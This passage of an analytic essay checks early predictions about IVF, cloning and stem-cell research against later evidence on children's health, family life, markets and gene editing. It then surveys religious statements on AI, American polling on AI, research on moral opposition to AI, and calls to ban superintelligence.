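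| Kass, 1979 | Surrogacy and embryo donation would confuse children about whose they were | Distress or poor family relationships | Children mostly do well, but less so when parents keep the secret | Partly borne out |
| Kass, by 1979 | Clinics would build up banks of embryos | Large stocks in storage | An estimated 1 to 1.5 million frozen embryos in the United States | Borne out |
| Corea, 1985 | Women would suffer for poor odds | Serious complications and frequent failure | Failure is common, serious complications much less so | Partly borne out |
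| Ramsey, 1979, and Corea, 1985 | A trade in wombs and eggs would follow | Open payment | Legal markets in much of the United States | Borne out |
| Ramsey, 1979 | Parents would begin to design their descendants | Choosing or altering embryos for their traits | Companies sell embryo selection; one scientist edited embryos that became children | Partly borne out |
| Ramsey, 1979 | Laboratories would take over pregnancy | A birth without a pregnancy | None | Not borne out |
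| U.S. bioethics commission, 1997 | Cloning would be unsafe for the child | Death or disability in cloned children | No known attempt at a birth; heavy losses in animals | Not testable |
| Women's health campaigners, 2002 | Research cloning would put women at risk for their eggs | Pressure on donors, or injury to them | Both happened in South Korea | Borne out |
| Robert Edwards and Sharpe, 1971 | IVF would help infertile couples | Births to such couples | 13 to 17 million births | Borne out |
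| John Edwards, a U.S. politician, 2004 | Stem cells would let paralysed people walk | Patients walking because of the treatment | Early trials only | Not borne out |

The number of predictions in the table that came true means little, because critics made far more than these ten and a different selection would give a different total. The kinds of prediction that tended to come true are more informative.

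### The health of IVF children

Like Watson, the head of obstetrics at Columbia University feared that IVF would do terrible harm. He destroyed what was probably the first human IVF experiment, and von Schondorf-Gleicher and colleagues quote him as telling a court that he "feared the creation of human monsters". That did not happen, but researchers have found smaller differences in children conceived through IVF.

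*Congenital heart defects in children born after assisted reproductive technology* (Sargisian, Petzold and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of heart defects, covers all 7.7 million children born alive in four Nordic countries over two to three decades. Of these, 171,735 were conceived through IVF or related treatments. Major heart defects affected 1.84% of the children conceived through these treatments and 1.15% of the others, or about one extra case for every 145 children conceived this way.

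IVF itself may not have caused all of these extra cases. Twins have more heart defects than single babies no matter how they were conceived, and IVF has produced many twins. The risk was also about the same for every type of treatment. Ulla-Britt Wennerholm, one of the researchers, said this may point to a common cause of the parents' infertility and the child's heart defect, according to Pharmacy Times (2024).

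To separate the effects of IVF from those of infertility, researchers need to compare IVF babies with babies whose parents had fertility problems but conceived without help. *Perinatal risks associated with infertility and medically assisted reproduction* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared IVF babies with 36,251 such babies, identified in New South Wales records, and with the babies of fertile parents. It left out twins and adjusted for differences such as the mother's age.

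| Outcome | Extra cases per 1,000 IVF babies, against fertile parents | Extra cases per 1,000 IVF babies, against infertile parents |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| Admission to newborn intensive care | 8.4 | No clear difference |
| Hospital stay before age two | 24.6 | 10.6 |
| Stillbirth | 1.5 | No clear difference |

On these figures, infertility explains roughly 16 of the 26 extra early births and the treatment about 10. The treatment's share may be smaller, because couples who eventually conceive without help probably had milder problems than those who needed IVF. Freezing the embryo first brought the extra risk of early birth close to zero, but it also made unusually large babies more common.

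Birth defects follow a similar pattern. Medical Xpress (2023) reports an earlier study from New South Wales that found about 40 extra major defects per 10,000 single IVF births. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared IVF babies with those of infertile parents. But IVF babies had about 20 extra defects of the genitals and urinary tract per 10,000 births, whichever comparison group the researchers used. This excess rose to about 48 per 10,000 when clinics injected a single sperm into the egg although the man had no fertility problem. Doctors developed sperm injection for infertile men, but most American IVF cycles now use it, so clinics could probably avoid some of this harm.

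The evidence is less certain for a rarer risk, faulty *imprinting*. Imprinting is the process that switches off either the mother's or the father's copy of certain genes. *Imprinting Disorders and Epigenetic Alterations in Children Conceived by Assisted Reproductive Technologies* concludes that two syndromes caused by faulty imprinting, Beckwith–Wiedemann and Silver–Russell, are more common after IVF, but studies of two others conflict. All four are so rare that few IVF children have them.

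Live Well News' *Frozen embryo transfer linked to twice the childhood cancer rate* (2026) reports a Danish study of 1.1 million children. The cancer rate was 41 per 100,000 a year after frozen transfer and 18 in the comparison group. If the difference is real and lasts throughout childhood, it means about four extra cases per 1,000 children by age 18. The researchers found no increase after conventional IVF. Childhood cancer is so rare that a doubled rate can depend on a small number of children, so researchers in other countries need to repeat the study.

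Kass had also feared infertility and learning difficulties. Louise Brown conceived her own children without treatment, but some studies have found poorer semen quality in the sons of men who needed sperm injection, perhaps because the sons inherited their fathers' problem. The epidemiologist Barbara Luke told a meeting in May 2026 that IVF children born at full term often do as well at school as their classmates, or slightly better (Progress Educational Trust, *What is the impact of fertility treatment*). Nobody knows how IVF affects people in old age, because the oldest people conceived this way are still in their forties.

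In 1979, Kass set the standard that IVF be no more dangerous than ordinary conception. IVF still falls slightly short of that standard, but most patients seem to accept his suggestion that loving parents might make up for a slightly higher risk.

### How the children fared in their families

Most IVF children grow up with the two people who supplied the egg and sperm. *Are the children alright?*, a review of research on children's psychological adjustment, includes a comparison of 769 British and American families, half of whom had used their own eggs and sperm. The children were as well adjusted in middle childhood as naturally conceived children.

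Children from donor eggs, donor sperm or surrogacy are a harder test. Some psychologists expected parents to be distant from a child who was not genetically theirs, as step-parents sometimes are. Others thought secrecy would be harmful, as it had been in adoption. Around 2000, the Cambridge psychologist Susan Golombok began following 51 egg donation families, 50 sperm donation families, 42 surrogacy families and 80 families who had conceived naturally. *Love and Truth* (Golombok, 2021) summarises six rounds of visits, made when the children were between 1 and 14.

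At first, the findings were nearly the opposite of what had been predicted. Mothers in the donor and surrogacy families were warmer towards their children at age one, and took more pleasure in them at age two, than mothers who had conceived naturally. Golombok thinks this was probably because the first group had struggled to have a child.

Some difficulties appeared later. At seven, children born through surrogacy had more psychological problems than donor-conceived children, but the gap had disappeared by ten. When the children were 14, egg donation families were getting on less well than sperm donation families, according to both the mothers and the teenagers. The differences were still within the normal range.

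Secrecy was a more consistent problem. By the time the children were seven, only 41% of egg donation parents and 28% of sperm donation parents had told them how they were conceived. Mothers who kept the secret had less warm relationships with their children than mothers who had conceived naturally. At 14, teenagers who had learned how they were conceived before starting school had better family relationships and higher well-being than those who had not. Parents who tell their children early may be better at talking to them, so Golombok's findings don't prove that openness caused the difference. They do fit Kass's claim that children need to know whom they come from, though some of the donor-conceived teenagers had little interest in finding out.

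*A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Reproductive Donation* (Golombok, Ilioi and colleagues, 2017) is much better at ruling out severe harm than mild harm. By the time the children were 14, it had 87 donor and surrogacy families to compare with 54 others. Samples of that size would reliably reveal only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. A difference of half a standard deviation would leave the average child in one group worse off than about two-thirds of the children in the other. Most of the parents were white, educated and financially secure, so the findings may not apply to poorer families, or to families whose community would reject the child if it knew about the donation or surrogacy.

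### What women went through, and what clinics sold

The drugs that make a woman's ovaries produce many eggs sometimes cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome. In severe cases, fluid leaks into the abdomen and chest, and a few women have died. Pregnancy makes the syndrome worse, so doctors can lower the risk by freezing all the embryos and transferring one in a later month. *Impact of embryo transfer strategies on children health outcomes* confirms that this strategy is linked to fewer cases.

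According to *Thematic analysis of a United Kingdom-wide survey to explore women’s perceptions*, IVF pregnancies carry a higher risk of high blood pressure, diabetes and early separation of the placenta. In the long run, women who have had IVF are no more likely to get breast cancer or cancer of the womb lining. They are more likely to get ovarian cancer, but the IVF drugs may not be the cause, because women who have never given birth already have a higher risk of it.

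Corea's complaint about the poor odds of IVF has proved more accurate than her fears for women's bodies. About nine in ten cycles still fail for women aged 42, and clinics also sell such patients extra tests and procedures of doubtful value. Von Schondorf-Gleicher and colleagues, several of whom work at a New York fertility centre, blame these "add-ons" for a fall in American birth rates from fresh embryos since 2010. But clinics were also moving many patients to frozen embryos in those years. If the patients with the best chances moved first, the rate for fresh embryos would have fallen even without add-ons.

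Their case against testing embryos for the wrong number of chromosomes is stronger. Many clinics reject embryos that fail this test, but some rejected embryos have produced healthy babies when doctors transferred them anyway. More than 100 Australian patients sued Monash IVF over a version of the test, saying it had led the clinic to destroy healthy embryos. Early critics, who expected clinics to discard unwanted embryos, did not foresee that a faulty test would lead clinics to discard embryos that patients wanted.

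Reproduction became a trade much as Ramsey and Corea had predicted. Ramsey warned the Ethics Advisory Board of "wombs-for-hire", and Americans and foreign couples who travel to the United States now pay surrogates openly. Surrogacy accounts for only 1 to 2% of IVF embryo transfers, according to Chertman. The wider fertility business grew faster. Between 1983 and 1988 the share of American IVF practices that were private and independent of hospitals rose from 11% to 32%, and some doctors exaggerated or invented their success rates. By 2022 three companies controlled three-quarters of the market in Australia and New Zealand.

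It is less clear whether the trade harms surrogates. Jadva, Shaw and colleagues (2025) found in *Surrogates 20 years on* that most of the surrogates they studied had no psychological problems two decades later. But results from richer countries provide little evidence about poor women who carry babies for foreigners. British law, for example, allows surrogates to receive only reasonable expenses.

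### Embryo selection and gene editing

Chertman quotes Edwards recalling that he and Steptoe spent a long afternoon at the start of their partnership discussing where their work might lead, including cloning, egg donation, surrogacy and choosing embryos by sex or genes. All of these except human cloning are now available somewhere.

Since the 1990s, couples who carry a serious inherited disease have used IVF to choose an embryo without it. This is the least controversial use, and British regulators have approved testing for more than 600 conditions, as Asplund notes. Parents in the United States can also choose a boy or a girl, which Britain and Australia forbid except for medical reasons. American companies such as Orchid and Genomic Prediction now rank embryos by their risk of common illnesses. (Chertman, who regards these developments favourably, once worked for Orchid.)

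Even so, "design" is too strong a word for most of this, because parents can only choose among the embryos they have, and each embryo is a random mixture of their genes. In 2019, researchers led by Shai Carmi in Jerusalem calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos by the genetic scores then available would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. Better scores would increase that gain, but it would be smaller for couples with only two or three embryos.

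Editing embryos comes closer to what Ramsey feared. In 2018, He Jiankui altered embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, without doing enough testing to know whether his changes would work as intended. Chertman adds that He Jiankui named Edwards and Steptoe as his role models because they went ahead without waiting for other scientists to agree. IVF therefore did lead to gene editing, since scientists need IVF to have embryos to edit, and He Jiankui also used its history to justify his work.

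Yet it took 40 years, and most scientists condemned the result. Interest has since revived. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to alter human embryos, so the company cannot currently begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo lawfully in the United States.

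### Cloned animals and human eggs

Nobody knows whether a cloned child would be healthy, but the animal results support warnings that trying to clone one would be dangerous. In 2018 a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys, and in 2024 another reported one surviving rhesus monkey from 113 embryos.

The fear that cloning would cause miscarriages and dead newborns was justified. Most of the losses happen before birth or soon after it, and the survivors often do well. Clones don't seem to age early, at least in sheep, though many people concluded that they did when Dolly died at six, about half a sheep's normal lifespan. In 2016 Kevin Sinclair's team at Nottingham examined 13 cloned sheep aged seven to nine, including four made from the same cells as Dolly, and found them healthy for their age.

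Research cloning produced no babies, but it harmed women who provided eggs. In 2002 Judy Norsigian, who led the women's health group behind the book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, warned a Senate committee that research cloning would require large numbers of eggs and expose the women who supplied them to risky drugs. Both soon happened in Hwang Woo Suk's work in South Korea. He claimed to have used 427 eggs in his two famous papers, but investigators found that his team had collected more than 2,000 from over 100 women. Some were paid, and some were junior researchers in his own laboratory. Several developed hyperstimulation syndrome from the drugs. They had taken these risks for nothing, because Hwang never made a stem cell line from a cloned embryo.

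Patients have also been harmed at clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments. In 2015 three women with failing eyesight went to a Florida clinic, where staff injected their eyes with cells from the women's own fat. The women lost most of their remaining vision. These clinics mostly use adult cells, which religious critics of embryo research had recommended as the ethical alternative. Opponents of embryo research were right that scientists could find another source of versatile cells, as Yamanaka showed in 2006, but avoiding embryos does not make a treatment safe.

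### Harms that few critics discussed

Multiple births probably harmed IVF children more than anything done in the laboratory. Clinics transferred several embryos at once to improve the odds of pregnancy, and by 2000 more than half of American IVF babies were twins, triplets or more. Such babies are born earlier and have more health problems than single babies. In the New South Wales study of birth defects, 7.6% of twins and triplets had a defect, compared with 4.6% of single babies, counting babies conceived both with and without treatment.

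Neither Ramsey's four reasons for opposing IVF nor the list of precautions that Kass gave doctors in 1971, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, mentions multiple births. The Harris poll's question about discarding all but one embryo was worded as if a doctor would transfer only one. The danger was fairly easy to see, since fertility drugs had already caused large multiple births in the 1960s.

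According to Chertman, clinics have largely solved the problem by transferring one embryo at a time. Von Schondorf-Gleicher and colleagues object that many women who have waited years for a child want twins, and that doctors should respect this. Their point about choice is fair, but the twins bear much of the risk, and Kass's original complaint about IVF was that it put the child at risk.

The early writers came closer to foreseeing very large groups of half-siblings. The Congressional Research Service said in 1972 that commercial sperm banks might need government intervention, and in 1984 the Warnock Committee proposed a limit of ten children per donor. But national limits don't stop a sperm bank from selling abroad. In December 2025 the BBC and other European broadcasters reported that one man, donor 7069, had fathered at least 197 children in several countries. He unknowingly carried a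 mutation that greatly raises the risk of cancer, and some of the children who inherited it have died.

Fertility fraud, in which a doctor secretly uses his own sperm, received even less attention. The Ethics Advisory Board wrote in 1979 about the consent of people who supply eggs and sperm, but in fertility fraud the doctor deceives his patient. Donald Cline, an Indiana doctor, fathered more than 90 children this way, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. His fraud came to light only after his patients' children began taking home DNA tests. Pancoast's secret insemination in the nineteenth century had already shown that a doctor could hide whose sperm he used.

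These harms came from ordinary weaknesses of medicine as a business. Clinics competed on success rates, sperm was cheap to ship, and nobody checked whose it was. Ramsey and Kass were thinking about the embryo and the meaning of parenthood, so they had little reason to examine these weaknesses. Corea came closer to the causes because she was thinking about money and male doctors.

### What the supporters promised

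IVF has given millions of infertile couples children, as Robert Edwards promised. But his 1999 prediction that it would soon be a sin to have a child with a serious genetic disease has not come true. Many couples now test for such diseases, but few people call it a sin not to test.

Other supporters promised more than IVF could deliver. Snead (2024), in *Assisted Reproduction*, quotes the biologist Gerald Schatten telling the President's Council on Bioethics in 2002 that reproductive medicine was helping parents realise dreams of "a disease free legacy". Embryo testing can avoid a known inherited disorder, but it can't prevent most illnesses, which depend on many genes, or on infection, accidents and age. Schatten was later a senior author of one of Hwang's fraudulent papers.

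Stem cell research attracted the boldest promises. In October 2004 John Edwards, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, told voters that if John Kerry became president, people like the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve would get up and walk. Although Kerry lost, scientists have had a fair chance to fulfil that promise, because President Obama widened federal funding in 2009 and other countries had been funding the research all along. In March 2025 Keio University in Tokyo reported on four recently paralysed patients treated with reprogrammed cells. One could stand without support and was learning to walk. The result is encouraging, but some patients recover a little without treatment, and these cells did not come from embryos.

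Diabetes is a better case for the supporters. In a trial published in 2025, ten of twelve people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving insulin-producing cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Recipients have to take drugs that suppress the immune system, so the treatment doesn't yet suit most patients. Still, it does roughly what supporters said it would, about 27 years after Thomson isolated human embryonic stem cells. They were wrong mainly about how long treatments would take and how many diseases they would help.

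### Two traps in keeping score

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, and the person who gave it will then look like an alarmist. This can only happen if people follow the advice. Doctors ignored Kass's call for a moratorium on IVF, so it can't be the reason that the wave of severe defects Watson expected didn't come. Almost everybody followed the advice against cloning a child, so the absence of injured clones is no evidence that cloning would have been safe.

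A warning was probably sound if the harm is common in countries that ignored it and rare in countries that acted on it. For example, British clinics cannot use one donor for more than ten families, so Britain should have fewer very large groups of half-siblings than countries with no limit.

Vague warnings are also hard to test, because almost any event can confirm them. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1972 that people saw in genetic engineering a potential for political abuse "unique in our history", but it didn't specify what kind of abuse or by when. Kass told Congress in *Preventing a Brave New World* (2001) that once laboratories had produced cloned embryos, "the eugenic revolution will have begun". Laboratories have since produced them. Those who agree with Kass can point to the companies that now rank embryos, though critics can reply that none of these companies uses cloning.

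In 1979 Kass estimated what federal funding of IVF might cost. The figure was specific enough to check, but the government never provided the funding, so it was never tested. Ramsey's first reason for opposing IVF was that it would bring further trauma to a country already divided over abortion. Americans fought about abortion for decades but mostly left IVF alone until the Alabama ruling of 2024, 45 years after he wrote. Because Ramsey set no date, his admirers can say the ruling proved him right, but they could also have kept waiting if the court had ruled the other way.

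## How religious bodies and the public judge AI so far

It is too early to check most predictions about advanced AI, but churches and the public are already judging it. The Catholic Church and the Southern Baptists both object to IVF as clinics usually practise it, but they have accepted AI as a technology and condemned only some of its uses. Americans use AI more every year, but far more of them expect it to harm society than to help it.

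### What religious bodies object to

In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government. The signatories promised to make AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure, and said that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. They assumed that companies would build AI. Pius XII had condemned IVF 22 years before the first IVF baby, but on AI the church began by talking to its developers. These conversations, known as the Minerva Dialogues, go back nearly a decade, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026).

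The Vatican set out its objections in *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence from January 2025. One of the two offices that issued it, the doctrinal office, had rejected IVF in 1987. *Antiqua et Nova* describes AI as a product of human intelligence, and human inventiveness as a gift from God. But it says that nobody should present an AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is gravely wrong. It supports using AI to help workers, but warns that employers may use it to watch them or make their jobs less skilled. It also repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose whom to kill.

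*Antiqua et Nova* contains no argument against AI comparable to the marital argument against IVF, which applied even when no embryos were lost. Using a chatbot to help a nurse with her paperwork involves none of the wrongs the document describes, as long as the chatbot is identified as a chatbot.

Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of his main subjects. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now raised similar questions about dignity, justice and labour. A year later he published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter that carries high teaching authority. PBS NewsHour's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he wants strong regulation and developers who work for the common good rather than for profit. Truthout's *Pope Leo Issues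 Encyclical Warning of AI’s Potential Dangers If Left Unregulated* (2026) quotes him as saying that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." A more accurate weapon would not remove that objection, just as a better technique would not remove the Vatican's marital objection to IVF. But that objection is to war, and a company could meet most of his other demands. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical, which Leo attended.

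Southern Baptists also responded to AI at a much earlier stage than they did to IVF. The Baptist Paper (2026) reports that in 2019 the denomination's public policy office, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, issued a statement of principles that more than 70 religious leaders signed. The signers denied that any machine should have the moral standing of a human being, or that soldiers could hand over their moral responsibility to a machine. They also condemned using AI for sexual purposes and did not want it to become a reason for people to live lives of pure leisure.

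The Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. It did not vote against IVF until the following year. The delegates called for "the utmost care and discernment" but also saw "unprecedented opportunities for advancement" (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*). The Christian Post (2023) says they approved the resolution overwhelmingly. In June 2026 a group of Southern Baptist leaders issued the Brentwood Statement, which Lifeway (2026), the denomination's publisher, addressed to churches. The leaders want Christians to resist a culture that values efficiency and convenience regardless of the consequences.

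Church members may be warier of AI than these statements suggest. The Baptist Paper cites a survey in which 28% of Protestant churchgoers were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% were unsure, which leaves about six in ten who were concerned. By contrast, members were more relaxed about IVF than their churches were.

Representatives of a Muslim peace forum in Abu Dhabi and of Israel's Chief Rabbinate signed the Rome Call at the Vatican in January 2023. The Archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders were among those who signed in Hiroshima that July. The signatures show little more than that these leaders share some broad principles. The Rome Call contains nothing like the detailed rules that Sunni jurists and Orthodox rabbis worked out for IVF, so a believer won't learn from it whether a particular use of AI is allowed.

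### More use and no more enthusiasm

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they used them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The size of the increase is approximate because the question changed between the two surveys. In the same 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one.

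Other pollsters also find more pessimists than optimists, but the size of the gap depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with randomly selected samples, including Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later repeated a question from one of the five.

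| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | AI's effect on society | 39% more harm than good | 52% | 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good | None | 34% |

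Quinnipiac reported no middle answer, and its positive share was by far the largest. Its negative share was 14 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share was 25 points higher. The questions differ in other ways, but this suggests that many people who choose the middle answer lean towards AI when they have to take a side. Quoting only the 9% therefore makes Americans sound more hostile than they are.

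The trend is also less simple than a steady souring. Pew has asked about concern and excitement every year since 2021, and separately about ChatGPT since 2023:

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Roser points out that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, so the 2021 figure is not quite comparable with later ones. Since 2023 the changes have been small enough to be sampling error, while the share of Americans using ChatGPT has more than doubled. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in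 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), and was 53% in September.

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Both changes are probably too large to be due to chance. Gallup also found the largest negative shift among people under 30, 47% of whom said that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

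This counts against the view that resistance fades with use, because younger adults use AI the most. In the February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. These averages don't show how individuals' views changed, and the young people who use AI most may still be more favourable than those who avoid it. But if use strongly reassured people, opinion should not have worsened most in the group with the most users.

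People seem to like what AI does for them. In the same survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only 49% used chatbots at all, so about six in ten users said they helped and one in ten said they hurt. But finding a chatbot useful at work teaches people little about some of their larger worries, such as whether AI will leave fewer jobs for others. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

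### Slowing AI down, and fear for human survival

Most Americans want AI developers to go more slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

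In the 1978 Harris poll, most women likewise wanted doctors to wait for further tests of IVF, but support for it did not collapse when doctors went ahead. So the majority who want AI slowed down won't necessarily turn against it if companies ignore them, although they might if something then goes badly wrong.

Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but "could potentially" is easy to agree with, and nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

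Views differ somewhat by party. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. On Pew's question, country makes a bigger difference than party. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

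### Who thinks AI is morally wrong

People can be more concerned than excited about AI without thinking it morally wrong. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, psychologists mostly at the University of Toronto, tried to measure moral opposition separately.

One study used 69,890 headlines from a large collection of American media, published between 2018 and 2024, to measure how much moral language appeared in headlines about AI. They contained slightly more than headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies that have met moral opposition for decades. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But headlines show how editors write about a subject, which may differ from how their readers feel. Moral language also doesn't always express opposition to AI, as in a headline about making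 AI fair.

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of people opposed it outright. Opponents answered further questions designed to distinguish moral conviction from practical worry. Most said all three of the following: no evidence of safety or benefit would change their minds (consequence insensitivity), a small amount of the use is as wrong as a large amount (quantity insensitivity), and it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom (universalism).

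This means that at least 22% of the whole sample (just over half of 44%) rejected the use with the most opponents whatever the consequences. For the use with the fewest opponents, the figure could be as low as 3%. The introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud they are.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI and found that most opponents of AI art, companions and legal tools disregarded risks and benefits. The exception was chatbots, the use that most people had tried. This may be because familiarity makes people think more practically about a technology. Another, simpler explanation is that people see love and justice as moral matters, but not looking something up.

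People who opposed one use of AI on moral grounds tended to oppose the others too. The researchers tested this with structural equation modelling, which checks whether a few hidden attitudes can account for the answers to many questions. A single attitude to AI in general accounted for the answers better than separate attitudes to its use in art, law and other areas. People who objected morally usually gave practical reasons, and the researchers infer that the moral feeling comes first and people then look for reasons.

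The finding that people's answers fit a single attitude is real, but it doesn't show whether the feeling or the reasoning came first. Someone who thinks that AI companies steal artists' work and can't be trusted has a reason to object to all of their products. That person's answers would also fit a single attitude, even though the reasoning came before the feeling. Giving practical reasons isn't a sign of bad faith either. Kass, for example, argued from both the risk to the child and the meaning of parenthood.

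The last study is the most persuasive because it followed the same people over time. The researchers contacted earlier participants again 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would have helped them. People whose moralization scores were one standard deviation above average, higher than about five in six people's, used AI 42% less than the average person. Moral opposition therefore goes along with giving up a benefit, which answering a survey doesn't require. The opposition may not be the cause, since people who already disliked using computers for such work could have scored high at the start and avoided AI later for that reason.

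### What a refusal to change one's mind shows

If these answers are literally true, and 22% of people will reject a use of AI whatever the evidence, opposition to that use can't fall below 22% until some of those people die. Psychologists have argued for ten years about whether to take such answers literally, mostly using genetically modified food as their example.

The argument began with *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016), which found that 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification of food. Of those opponents, 71% wanted it prohibited no matter the risks and benefits, which is 45% of the whole sample. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), the share of opponents who answered this way was 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France. Those who wanted prohibition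 regardless were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it than other opponents.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* disputes the 2016 result. Its five studies found that many of the supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers explained the question more carefully and screened out people who couldn't answer it, the share of absolutists fell to almost nothing. Most opponents were willing to accept modified food once they had help imagining a world where it was safe and useful.

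Inbar, one of the psychologists who had found absolute opposition, later tested it with Waldhof in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops* (2022), a survey of 3,025 Germans. A large majority of opponents said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their view, as did a substantial minority of supporters. But when asked follow-up questions, many gave answers that didn't fit an unconditional ban or an unconditional permission. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that people who say that nothing would change their minds are expressing a strong moral belief rather than describing the law they would want. Inbar also worked on the AI study, so the same caution presumably applies there.

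Much the same happens with values unrelated to food. Baron and Leshner (*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, 2000) studied people who said that certain things, such as old forests, should never be traded for money. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on these values.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as changing one's mind. A person may tell a psychologist that genetically modified food would be acceptable if it were perfectly safe, yet never believe a company that claims to have made some. Such distrust matters for AI because, in a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the evidence that AI is safe comes mainly from those companies, it may not persuade people who would accept it from another source.

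A stated refusal is good evidence that someone feels strongly now and fair evidence of how they will behave over the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about opinion in twenty years. Nobody seems to have put this question to opponents of IVF in 1978, so we can't check whether people who would have given that answer later changed their minds. People who opposed cloning for religious reasons, or because they feared for individuality, do seem to have kept their view, but they have not yet had to weigh it against a healthy cloned child. The question also doesn't measure how firm the views of people who do not oppose AI today are, and many of the young adults who turned against it between 2024 and 2026 would not have counted as opponents at the start.

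### Campaigns to ban superintelligence

The largest organised refusal of AI concerns superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks and that nobody has yet built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

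The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The first condition makes this refusal quite different from the one in the moralization study, because the signatories say what evidence would change their minds. The prohibition is closer to the moratorium Kass proposed for IVF, and it has the same weakness if scientists can't show that superintelligence is safe without building it. The second condition goes further than Kass did, because the public could refuse even a safe system.

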